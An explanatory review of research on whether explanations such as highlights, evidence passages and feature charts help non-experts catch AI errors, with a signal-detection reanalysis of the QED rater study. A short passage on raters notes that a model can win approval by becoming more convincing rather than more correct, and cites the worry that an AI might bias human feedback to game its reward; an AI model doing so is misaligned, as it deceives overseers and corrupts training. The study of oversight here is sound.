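# Whether explanations let non-experts detect errors in AI outputs

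## The question and how error detection is measured

People often have to decide whether an AI system's answer is right when they could not have worked it out themselves. To help them, developers commonly attach an explanation, such as a highlighted phrase, a quotation from a source, a written argument, or a chart of the factors behind a score. They hope that seeing the grounds for an answer will help people notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in question answering, reasoning problems, medicine and hiring, with conflicting results.

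In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each participant read the applicants' CVs and saw a score from 0 to 100% for each applicant, which supposedly came from an algorithm. The researchers had set the scores themselves, making three accurate and three 40% below the applicant's true suitability. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart with each score, showing the positive or negative influence of five features, such as the final grade and English skills.

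Applicant 4 got one of the low scores. The chart showed that the final grade counted strongly against the applicant and that English skills did so less strongly, but the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade, fluent English and two years of work experience. The researchers had designed the charts so that anyone who compared them with the CVs could see that something had gone wrong. Participants with charts nevertheless stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without them, though the effect was modest (a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and distance from a wrong score). The charts made little difference for the accurate scores. Of the participants, 88 had selected applicants before, but accounting for that experience did not change the result.

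### Who relies on these judgements

An overseer here is a person whose task is to accept or reject an AI's output. Some overseers are raters, whom companies hire to judge a model's answers in a study or during training. Training uses the raters' verdicts as the reward, which makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they approved. A rater who approves a wrong answer therefore trains the model to give more wrong answers, and a model can get approval by becoming more convincing as well as more correct. *Can we trust the judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes to Christiano the worry that an AI might systematically bias human feedback to game its reward.

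Ordinary users make the same judgement less formally. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a rash decides whether to act on the reply, and usually nobody checks afterwards.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for hiring. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, to "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" with the interpretation tools available, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm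 each identification separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

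The article covers awareness and interpretation but does not require measuring whether overseers catch wrong outputs. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, criticizes the Act for assuming that oversight will work. The piece proposes testing, for every high-risk use, whether people follow the system's advice when it is good and ignore or correct it when it is poor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

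*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that domain experts or people trained to spot AI failures usually take the formal role of overseer. But whether someone is an expert depends more on the question than on their profession. A non-expert is someone who could not reliably produce or confirm the answer from their own knowledge, so a good lawyer is a non-expert when checking a translation from a language they can't read. Non-experts may be more likely to defer to AI. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* draws on experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect was weaker among people with expertise in forecasting.

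### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is anything that accompanies an AI's answer to help a person understand or judge it. This broad definition covers things that have little in common.

- A highlight marks the words, or the parts of an image, that bear on the answer. The raters in the QED study of 2020 worked with highlights.
- An evidence passage is source text against which a reader can check the answer.
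- A justification is text in which a model argues that its answer is right.
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers.
- A critique points out faults in an answer, and may come from a second model.

Charts of feature influence, like those in the hiring experiment, are similar to highlights in that they single out parts of the input without arguing for anything. An evidence passage adds text that the model did not write. A justification comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt, so a reader who cannot check it has learned only that the model can argue for its answer. An explanation's verifiability is how far it lets someone confirm an answer with less effort than working it out.

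People often confuse three questions about explanations: whether people like them, whether they are faithful, and whether they help people catch errors. Liking is the easiest to measure, usually with a questionnaire about trust, satisfaction or understanding. In the hiring experiment, participants with charts reported understanding the algorithm better than participants without them (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). Judged by the questionnaire alone, the charts would have looked like a success, but the participants who had them kept closer to the wrong scores.

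A faithful explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Many explanations do this only roughly or not at all, and Hunsicker and colleagues point out that current methods may only approximate a system's rationale. Faithfulness matters to an engineer who wants to repair the system, but for an overseer it is neither sufficient nor necessary. A complete and exact list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to believe the answer. The hiring charts also matched their scores, because the researchers lowered the bars along with the wrong scores, but the match didn't help anyone. An unfaithful explanation can still expose an error. For example, a model may choose a quotation after it has settled on an answer. The quotation then doesn't show how the model reached the answer, but a reader can still catch the error by noticing that the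 quotation contradicts it.

To measure whether an explanation helps people catch errors, an experimenter has to show people answers known to be right or wrong, with and without the explanation, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept in each case.

### The measures

Two rates describe how well an overseer judges an AI's answers. Right-answer acceptance is the share of the AI's correct answers that the overseer accepts. Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of its incorrect answers that they accept, and one minus that share is the error detection rate. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, so it raises wrong-answer acceptance. Accuracy, the measure that studies report most readily, is the share of all the overseer's verdicts that are correct, so it combines the two rates.

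Neither rate means much alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The person scores 100%, but could have a perfect memory or none at all. The encyclopedia calls testing with only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. An experiment on explanations would make the same mistake if it showed people only wrong answers. If the people given explanations rejected more of those answers, they might have become better at judging answers or just more suspicious.

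In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, meaning how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. They also apply the framework to unfair outputs, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to define what counts as an error.

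The theory works like this. Every answer leaves the overseer with an impression of how right it seems, somewhere on a scale from weak to strong. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem better than some right ones. The overseer accepts whatever lies above a cut-off. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the person's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"):

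d′ = z(right-answer acceptance) − z(wrong-answer acceptance)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. d′ does not depend on where the person sets the cut-off. In the encyclopedia's example, one person says "old" to 84% of old faces and 16% of new ones, while another says it to 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to say "old".

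Langer and colleagues treat the error as the thing to detect, so reporting a real error counts as a success. *Can we trust the judge?*, which covers people who judge debates between AIs, counts accepting a true claim as a success. Either choice gives the same d′. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), swapping acceptances for rejections changes the sign of both terms and reverses the order of the subtraction, and these changes cancel.

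*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. An evidence passage can supply a missing cue, and a highlight can draw attention to one that was already there. A justification mostly affects interpretation, and it can do so without improving discrimination (d′), because an explanation improves discrimination only if it affects people differently when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model argues equally well for its right and its wrong answers. Every answer then seems somewhat better, so more of both kinds clear the cut-off, but the distance between the two kinds stays the same. This is an acceptance shift: people become more ready to accept answers of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. The two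 rates cannot show whether the answers seemed better or the person lowered the cut-off, because both have the same effect on which answers are accepted.

Explanations can also shift people towards rejecting AI outputs. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes a study led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas at Austin, in which an AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Some participants saw highlights on words relevant to the job, and others saw them on words related to gender. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights were on gendered words. Their overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of highlight made people more accurate than no explanation.

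The same caution applies to differences between people. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers who were sceptical of AI detected its errors more reliably and were more accurate overall than reviewers who favoured it. Attitude predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics may look harder, but a person who rejects more outputs of every kind will also catch more errors, without being any better at telling them from correct outputs. If errors are frequent enough, that person's accuracy will rise too.

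d′ has weaknesses of its own. It has no defined value when someone accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, which happens easily when each person judges only a few. The usual repair is to take off half a response, so that 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. The encyclopedia regards a better experiment, with more or harder items, as the proper cure. The assumption of equally wide bell curves can fail as well, and some researchers prefer the area under a curve that plots the two acceptance rates against each other as the cut-off moves. And when a person sees two answers side by side and picks the better one, there is no cut-off to worry about, so plain percent correct will do.

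### A worked example, and the effect of the error rate

In an invented example, people without an explanation accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while people with an explanation accept 91% and 60%. The value of d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 without the explanation and 1.34 − 0.25 = 1.09 with it, so the explanation has not helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their cut-off has moved towards acceptance, from about 0.3 to about 0.8 standard deviations away from the midpoint between the two averages.

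Accuracy tells a more confusing story, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the share of wrong answers, then

accuracy = (1 − e) × right-answer acceptance + e × (1 − wrong-answer acceptance)

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer acceptance | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 40% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Accuracy, half the answers wrong | 70% | 65.5% |
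| Accuracy, one in ten wrong | 78% | 85.9% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 answers, half wrong | 200 | 300 |
| Missed errors per 1,000 answers, one in ten wrong | 40 | 60 |

The explanation appears to do harm when half the answers are wrong. If only one in ten is wrong, the same explanation and the same behaviour produce a gain of almost eight points, even though the explanation still makes people miss 50% more errors. The gain becomes a loss when the error rate exceeds 11/31, or about 35%, the point at which the 11 points gained on right answers balance the 20 points lost on wrong ones.

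When one answer in ten is wrong, whether the gain is real depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 answers, people with the explanation reject 99 fewer right answers (81 instead of 180) but miss 20 more errors. They are worse off if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is unlikely for a film recommendation but close to certain for a drug dose.

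High accuracy is also easy to achieve when errors are rare. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything scores 90%, which is higher than both columns of the table, but catches no errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its good answers from its bad ones. If they overruled it every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to their own 80%. An overseer who aimed only for accuracy would hardly ever object when errors are this rare. In signal detection theory, for an overseer with a d′ of 1.09, one error in ten, and both kinds of mistake counted equally, the most accurate cut-off lies about two standard deviations towards acceptance (the natural logarithm of 9, divided by d′). At that cut-off, the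 overseer scores 90.2% and catches about 7% of the errors.

This is one reason why experimenters often make half the answers wrong, as Hunsicker and colleagues did. Participants who accept every answer then score 50%, as do those who reject every answer, so neither habit can be mistaken for skill. The other reason is that only the wrong answers can show how often participants accept wrong answers, and a participant who judges 20 answers from an AI that errs one time in ten will see only about two wrong ones.

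The drawback of using a 50% error rate is that the accuracy results depend on it. At that rate, the share of wrong answers people accept and the share of right answers they reject count equally towards accuracy, so a drift towards acceptance like the one in the table lowers accuracy. The same drift would raise accuracy in a product whose answers are mostly right. A finding that explanations "reduced" or "improved" accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate.

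The error rate probably also affects how participants behave. In memory experiments, according to the encyclopedia, telling participants that half the items are old and half new serves to set a neutral cut-off. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tests information about error rates as a treatment, comparing a message that gives the AI's percentage of errors with one saying only that it can make mistakes. Participants who know or sense that half the answers are wrong have good reason to be warier than users of a tool that rarely fails, so their acceptance rates may well be too low to represent ordinary use. Of the usual measures, d′ is the most likely to carry over, but that assumes people look as closely when errors are rare as when they are common.

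People do not seem to adjust very well when an AI's error rate changes. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI that they believed to be 96% accurate. Its real accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in later blocks. Participants were about 81% accurate in the first block, less than if they had accepted every recommendation. Their accuracy fell to 58% in the last block, so they did override many of the wrong recommendations, but the unaided judgements that half of the participants also gave for each recording did not get worse as the AI did. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that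 the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. The study cannot isolate the effect of the error rate, because the blocks always came in the same order and the sound and picture of the heartbeat did not match in the last one. The participants also had medical training and could listen to the heart for themselves.

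## The QED rater study

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) introduces a format for explaining answers to factual questions and tests whether such explanations help users spot a question-answering system's mistakes. The 354 people hired as raters had no relevant training and only a paragraph of text to go on. The paper concludes that the explanations helped to a statistically significant degree, but its figures support a weaker conclusion. Marking the evidence in the passage helped a little, and the full explanation did not clearly help more than highlighting one sentence.

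### The explanation format

A QED explanation connects a question to a passage that answers it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. The first of the passage's three sentences describes "a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki", the second says the film is based on a novel by Diana Wynne Jones, and the third names Toshio Suzuki as the producer. The answer is Hayao Miyazaki, and the explanation has three steps.

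1. Sentence selection picks the one sentence that implies the answer, in this case the first.
2. Referential equality pairs phrases in the question with phrases in the sentence that refer to the same thing. Here "the film howl's moving castle" in the question goes with the title at the start of the sentence.
3. Entailment replaces the paired phrases with X and the answer with a blank, and checks whether what is left of the sentence implies what is left of the question. If X is a film written and directed by somebody, then that somebody wrote X.

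A reader can check each step separately. Suppose the sentence had said only that Miyazaki directed the film, and the system had still named him as the writer. Sentence selection and referential equality would look the same as before, since the sentence is still about the right film. The mistake would show up at the entailment step, because "X is a film directed by Miyazaki" does not imply "Miyazaki wrote X". Lamm and colleagues call this a predicate error.

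Suppose the system had answered "Diana Wynne Jones". Jones wrote a novel called *Howl's Moving Castle*, so the entailment step holds, but the pairing equates the film in the question with that novel, which is a reference error. If the question had left out the words "the film", both answers would be defensible, and Lamm and colleagues suggest that a system could then give both, each with an explanation that shows its assumption.

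Pairing phrases is harder than this example suggests. A reader looking for the number of seats in the University of Michigan's stadium finds the answer in a sentence that begins "Its official capacity", and has to look further back to learn what "its" refers to. Some references are only implied, as when a passage about a talent show's eleventh season mentions "the winner" and the reader has to infer of what. Only 12 of 100 pairs sampled from the team's data used the same words in the question and the passage.

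The data came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers that human annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles. Three of the paper's authors worked through about 9,000 of these questions, at roughly two minutes each. They judged 10% of the marked answers to be mistakes. Of the valid answers, 77% fitted the QED format. The others often needed more than one sentence, as with the filming locations of *And Then There Were None*, which are spread over several. On 100 examples that all three annotated, pairs of annotators agreed an average of 73.9% of the time about whether an example was valid and fitted the format. Lamm and colleagues attribute the disagreement to one annotator who applied the single-sentence rule more strictly.

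### The raters' task

The researchers divided the raters, all US residents and native English speakers, into three groups. Every rater saw a question and a passage with an answer highlighted in it, and judged whether the answer was correct. The first group, of 121 raters, saw nothing else. The second group, of 117, also saw a highlight on the sentence that was supposed to justify the answer. The third group, of 116, saw the sentence highlight and also markings that paired phrases in the question with phrases in the sentence.

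The markings showed sentence selection and referential equality but not entailment. Raters in the QED group could see that the system had supposedly matched one film with another, but they had to judge for themselves whether the rest of the sentence answered the question.

The study used 100 questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. To make the task hard, the researchers chose cases that an existing question-answering model had misjudged. The wrong answers were the model's confident guesses on passages that contained no answer. The right answers were ones that human annotators had marked in passages where the model was not confident about the answer. As a result, the wrong answers tend to be wrong for subtle reasons. One depends on treating the White House and a State Capitol building as the same place. Another comes from a sentence that gives the number of people over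 65, when the question asks how many are over 50.

Because of this choice of items, a product that showed only its confident answers would have shown users all of the study's wrong answers and none of its right ones. Raters also never saw a system pick the wrong phrase from a passage that contained the right answer, which is another way such systems fail. If the raters had seen the model's own confidence, it would have misled them on every item. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the QED gain marginal in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, and criticize the study for not comparing explanations with a well-calibrated confidence score. The criticism is fair, but these 100 questions would not have allowed a proper comparison.

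The annotators made the explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model that reasons in QED steps. For a right answer, they used the ordinary QED explanation. For a wrong answer, they marked the phrases that would have to refer to the same thing if the answer were correct. In the White House example, this meant pairing the two buildings. The paired phrases usually refer to closely related things that turn out on inspection to be different.

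The raters knew none of this. The researchers told them that the highlighting came from an automated system that was wrong "about half of the time", and advised them not to search the web or use other sources. They also told raters who saw explanations that the system had used the highlighted material to produce its answer. The answer-only group was not told this, so its results differ from those of the other groups partly because of the markings and perhaps partly because of what the raters believed about them. This problem does not affect the comparison between the sentence highlight and the full explanation, because both of those groups were told the same thing.

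### What the raters caught

The raters made 14,115 judgements, about 40 each. The percentages below come from the journal version, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2021). The last two rows are calculated from those percentages using the formulas of signal detection theory.

| | Answer only | Sentence highlighted | Full QED highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.4% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
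| Wrong answers rejected | 44.3% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| All answers accepted | 73.1% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| d′ | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the midpoint towards acceptance | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Raters without an explanation missed 557 of every 1,000 wrong answers. Those shown a highlighted sentence missed 529, and those shown the full explanation missed 503. The improvement would be noticeable in a large operation, but even raters with the full explanation missed about half of the errors, although the evidence was on the screen.

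Lamm and colleagues found that raters accepted roughly 71% of the answers, although the raters knew that about half were wrong. The researchers call this confirmation bias. They don't consider it a flaw in the study, because they deliberately left the raters untrained to imitate ordinary users. But some of the imbalance probably comes from the items. The wrong answers were ones that a good model had already got wrong, while the right answers had been difficult for the model but were easy for people. Raters judged even the easiest wrong answer less accurately than the average right answer, and nearly everyone accepted the hardest wrong answers. With items like these, people will accept too many answers even if they have no general tendency to say yes.

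If pairing the phrases works as intended, it should help most with reference errors, because it puts the mismatched phrases side by side. In a predicate error, the mismatch is in the unmarked words. Detection of reference errors rose 6.3 points, from 44.7% with no explanation to 51.0% with the full one, while detection of predicate errors rose 4.3 points, from 43.9% to 48.2%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and with only 50 wrong answers across the two kinds it could easily be chance. The markings do not seem to have drawn attention away from the unmarked words, since detection of predicate errors also rose.

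### How certain the gain is

The 14,115 judgements are not independent, because each rater made about 40 of them and each question received about 140. If one group happened to contain more careful readers, its score would rise for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Lamm and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how accurate each rater is and how easy each question is, and accounts for both when estimating the effect of the explanations.

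The model's estimates are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct verdict divided by the chance of an incorrect one, so zero means a 50% chance. For an average rater who sees a wrong answer of average difficulty without an explanation, the log-odds are −0.31, which is about a 42% chance of catching the error. Full QED highlighting adds 0.25, which raises the log-odds to −0.06 and the chance to 48.5%. The sentence highlight instead adds 0.15 to the original −0.31, which raises the chance to 46%.

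Both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.11, so the plausible range for the full explanation is about 0.03 to 0.47, or a gain of one to nearly twelve percentage points. Lamm and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015 for the full explanation and 0.08 for the sentence highlight, so only the full explanation had a significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The results don't establish that the full explanation beat the sentence highlight. Compared directly, their effects on wrong answers differ by 0.10, which is less than the uncertainty in either one. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes inferring a difference between two effects because only one is significant as a common mistake in applied research.

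The differences between questions were much larger than any of these effects. Without an explanation, raters had about a 23% chance of detecting a wrong answer one standard deviation (0.90 in log-odds) harder than average, and a 64% chance of detecting one that much easier than average. The standard deviation between raters was 0.63. Finding better raters would have increased detection more than adding the markings.

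The model may also overstate the certainty of the result. It allows some questions to be harder than others, but assumes that an explanation adds the same amount to the log-odds on every wrong answer. If the markings made some errors obvious and others more convincing, 50 wrong answers would be a small sample of their effects, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The model also gives each rater a single accuracy figure for right and wrong answers alike. That figure cannot represent a rater who accepts nearly everything, and so does very well on right answers and very badly on wrong ones. If one group happened to contain more such raters, the model could attribute part of the resulting difference to the explanations.

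### The reported drop on right answers

Lamm and colleagues also report that full QED highlighting significantly lowered accuracy on right answers. In the raw averages, however, raters accepted 90.4% of right answers without an explanation and 90.6% with the full one. That is a rise of 0.02 in log-odds, whereas the published coefficients (2.94 without an explanation and 2.69 with it) imply a fall of 0.25. The model adjusts for which raters judged which questions, which can move the estimate, but a shift this large would be surprising because each group judged more than 2,000 right answers.

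A more likely reason is an error in adding up the model's terms. In a model of this kind, an explanation's effect on right answers is its general effect plus the amount that effect changes when the answer is right. If the published 2.69 leaves out the general effect of 0.25, the true figure is 2.94, the same as with no explanation. The same kind of correction changes the sentence highlight's effect on right answers from 0.10 to 0.25. The corrected effects, 0 and 0.25, are close to the effects calculated from the raw averages, 0.02 and 0.26.

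The published uncertainties also fit this account. Each coefficient for right answers is supposed to measure the gap between the 50 right answers and the 50 wrong ones, so all three should be about equally uncertain. But the standard deviation is 0.21 for the answer-only group and 0.13 for the other two, and 0.13 is about what one would expect for the extra term alone. This is probably a slip, but Lamm and colleagues do not list the terms separately, so it can't be confirmed.

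The two readings lead to different conclusions about the full explanation. With the coefficients as published, it raised the log-odds of rejecting wrong answers by 0.25 and lowered the log-odds of accepting right ones by 0.25, which would mean it only made raters more likely to reject any answer. With the corrected figures, it helped on wrong answers and did no harm on right ones. The sentence highlight did better on either reading because it raised the log-odds of a correct judgement on both kinds of answer, by 0.15 on wrong answers and by 0.10 or 0.25 on right ones, depending on the reading.

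### Better judgement or more rejection

The raw averages give the same ranking. Without an explanation, d′ was 1.16. The sentence highlight raised it to 1.36 and the full explanation to 1.31. Both groups with explanations told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the answer-only group, and the full explanation had no advantage over the highlighted sentence. The full-explanation group's half-point lead in accuracy came from its raters' cut-off, which was closer to the midpoint.

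Raters who saw the full explanation caught 5.4 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did. If their d′ had risen to 1.31 but their cut-off had matched the answer-only group's, they would have caught 47.2%, a gain of 2.9 points. The other 2.5 points came from a shift in the cut-off, which made them more willing to reject answers. With the answer-only group's cut-off, raters who saw only the highlighted sentence would have caught 48.2%.

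Lamm and colleagues noticed the shift and suggest that people become less inclined to mark answers correct as explanations become more complex. They point to the fall in overall acceptance from 73.1% to 72.6% to 70.5%. Most of that fall came when the pairing of phrases was added. The extra markings may have made raters more careful, or they may just have made answers look more doubtful, including the right ones.

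These values of d′ are approximate. Morey et al. (2008) show that averaging over people or test items before computing d′ distorts it, and these values come from averages over both. The mixed-effects model offers a rough check, since it describes an average rater with an average question. Its estimates, with the correction for right answers, give a d′ of about 1.30 without an explanation, 1.51 with the sentence highlight and 1.46 with the full explanation. All three are higher than before, but in the same order and about as far apart. The coefficients as published give a wider gap between the two kinds of explanation, with 1.44 for the highlight and 1.34 for the full explanation.

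The full explanation's small lead in accuracy also depends on the study's error rate. Raters who saw the full explanation caught 2.6 percentage points more of the wrong answers than raters who saw the highlighted sentence, but accepted 1.8 points fewer of the right ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the full explanation had slightly higher accuracy overall. If people behaved as they did in the study, the highlighted sentence would give higher accuracy at error rates below about 41%. With one answer in ten wrong, raters would be 87.9% accurate with the highlighted sentence and 86.5% accurate with the full explanation.

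### What hand-made explanations leave open

The study gives fair evidence that untrained readers catch slightly more errors when someone has marked the relevant evidence well. Lamm and colleagues go further and present the study as a test of "a faithful QED system". They argue that users will notice when such a system goes wrong because its explanation will show where. That may be true, but the experiment did not include such a system. The model that made the wrong guesses did not reason in QED steps, and the annotators who wrote its explanations knew which guesses were wrong.

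That knowledge matters most for the wrong answers. The annotators marked the phrases that would have to match for the answer to be correct, which made each reference error visible. A real system would not necessarily mark those phrases. In the White House example, it might mark a phrase that does match and leave the two buildings unmarked. The reader would then see a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no errors.

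Explanations written by a model would also lead raters to reject more right answers. In the study, right answers came with flawless explanations, but the models that the team trained to write QED explanations made many mistakes. When the model that was best at pairing phrases was given the correct answer, 68% of the pairs it proposed were right, and it found 61% of the pairs it should have found. A rater who sees a bad pairing beside a right answer has a reason to reject the answer. The same model chose the correct sentence 94% of the time, so the technology of the time could supply the sentence highlight fairly reliably, but not the pairings that the study's third group saw.

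There are no such figures for wrong answers. The team's dataset contains QED explanations only for valid answers, and the researchers tested their models only on passages known to contain an answer. It is unknown how those models would have explained their own mistakes, even though an overseer most needs the explanation when the answer is wrong. The researchers concede in the preprint that the models' explanations were not guaranteed to be causally connected to their answers.

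It is uncertain whether hand-made explanations set an upper limit on how much machine-made ones can help. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, collected 156 explanations from 40 people and compared them with machine-made ones in a question-answering experiment with 136 participants. The words people highlighted overlapped little with those the machine methods picked out. Participants found the human highlights more helpful, but no type of explanation led to significantly better performance than another, and scores were highest with the machine highlights that participants liked least. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so an explanation that made participants suspicious could raise their scores without making them better at judging answers.

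A gain of the size that Lamm and colleagues found does not seem to require human annotators. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) gave raters model-produced highlights, and the log-odds of a correct verdict rose by 0.24.

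## Highlights and passages: experiments in which the answer can be checked against a text

Raters in the QED study and in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues could read the whole passage, with or without highlights. People who ask a voice assistant or a chatbot a question often get an answer without any text to check it against. Showing them a passage gives them new information, while highlighting only directs a reader's attention within a passage. The two have had different effects on error detection.

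### Giving people evidence they did not have

González and colleagues hired 525 crowd workers and divided them equally among seven versions of a task. Each worker judged 40 answers from a system that searched Wikipedia, and half of the answers were wrong. The questions came from Natural Questions, which the QED study also used. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting, so they would gain on average by accepting any answer that was more likely right than wrong. They were not allowed to look anything up.

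One group heard only the answer. Another also heard how confident the system was, in a sentence such as "I am 41 percent confident that the answer is two". The researchers had calibrated these figures, adjusting them so that answers with a stated confidence of 41% would be right about 41% of the time. The other five groups got the confidence figure, the title of a Wikipedia article and some evidence from it. Three listened to the evidence and two read it.

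Workers who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. The confidence figure raised this to 68.1%, and a spoken sentence from the article raised it to 75.6%. Both gains were statistically significant. Workers who read the evidence were 74.7% accurate with a single sentence and 77.6% accurate with a passage of about 100 words, but this difference was not significant.

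The table shows how often workers accepted right and wrong answers in the four groups for which the paper reports wrong-answer acceptance. Because half of the answers were wrong, right-answer acceptance equals twice the accuracy, minus one, plus wrong-answer acceptance. The result is approximate because the analysis leaves out each worker's first four questions.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted (calculated) | d′ (calculated) |
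|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, spoken | 68.1% | 40% | 76% | 0.97 |
| Confidence and sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% | 85% | 1.46 |
| Confidence and sentence, written | 74.7% | 32% | 81% | 1.36 |
| Confidence and passage, written | 77.6% | 30% | 85% | 1.57 |

With evidence, workers accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so the evidence helped them tell the two apart and didn't just change how often they accepted answers. Their d′, a measure of this ability, rose by between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with about 0.2 in the QED study. Workers who read a sentence of evidence took about 10 seconds per question, roughly as long as those who heard only the answer and the confidence figure.

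Nobody in the experiment read an answer without evidence, so the written conditions differ from the confidence condition in both medium and evidence. The difference in medium probably matters little for the single sentence, which worked about equally well in speech and in writing.

The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. González and colleagues removed cases in which the system had found the right answer in a passage that did not support it. In one, the question was who plays Oscar in *The Office*, and the passage described Oscar Nuñez only as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. Every right answer workers saw therefore came with a passage that supported it. A real system would sometimes show a right answer with a passage that did not, and careful readers would reject some of those answers.

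Longer evidence worked badly in speech. Workers who heard the full passage were 70.4% accurate, significantly below the 77.6% for those who read it and not significantly better than workers who had only the confidence figure. The recording lasted 30 to 40 seconds. A listener can't skip ahead or look back at the question, and has to remember the beginning of the passage until it ends. Nearly 65% of listeners found the responses too long, while over 85% of readers found the same text the right length.

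The researchers hoped that a summary would solve this problem. For each answer, they wrote one sentence that kept the main point of the original sentence and added relevant facts from the rest of the passage. The summary took as long to hear as the original sentence, but workers who heard it were only 71.3% accurate, and more of them complained about length. González and colleagues suspect that the summaries contained too many facts for 15 seconds.

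Most of these differences did not show up in workers' own opinions. At least 80% found the responses helpful in every condition that included a confidence figure, with or without evidence. Half of those who heard only the answer called it helpful.

### Errors that people accepted despite the evidence

Even with a written passage, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers. In each condition, people made most of their mistakes on about 50 of the 120 questions, and about 40 of these were the same across conditions. The form of the evidence therefore had little effect on which errors people missed. One annotator sorted the questions by what seemed to have misled people.

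In 60 to 65% of the mistakes, workers accepted an answer because it seemed plausible. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence. Its evidence gave his birth name and described him as a Portuguese priest and friar, but did not mention adoption or patronage. A Catholic saint was still a plausible answer, and many workers accepted it.

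Another 30 to 35% came from overlap between the words of the question and those of the evidence. One question asked how many teams are in baseball's National League. The system answered 30, and its evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but the same sentence went on to include the American League and gave the number in each league as 15. Workers who stopped reading when the words matched the question missed the correct answer.

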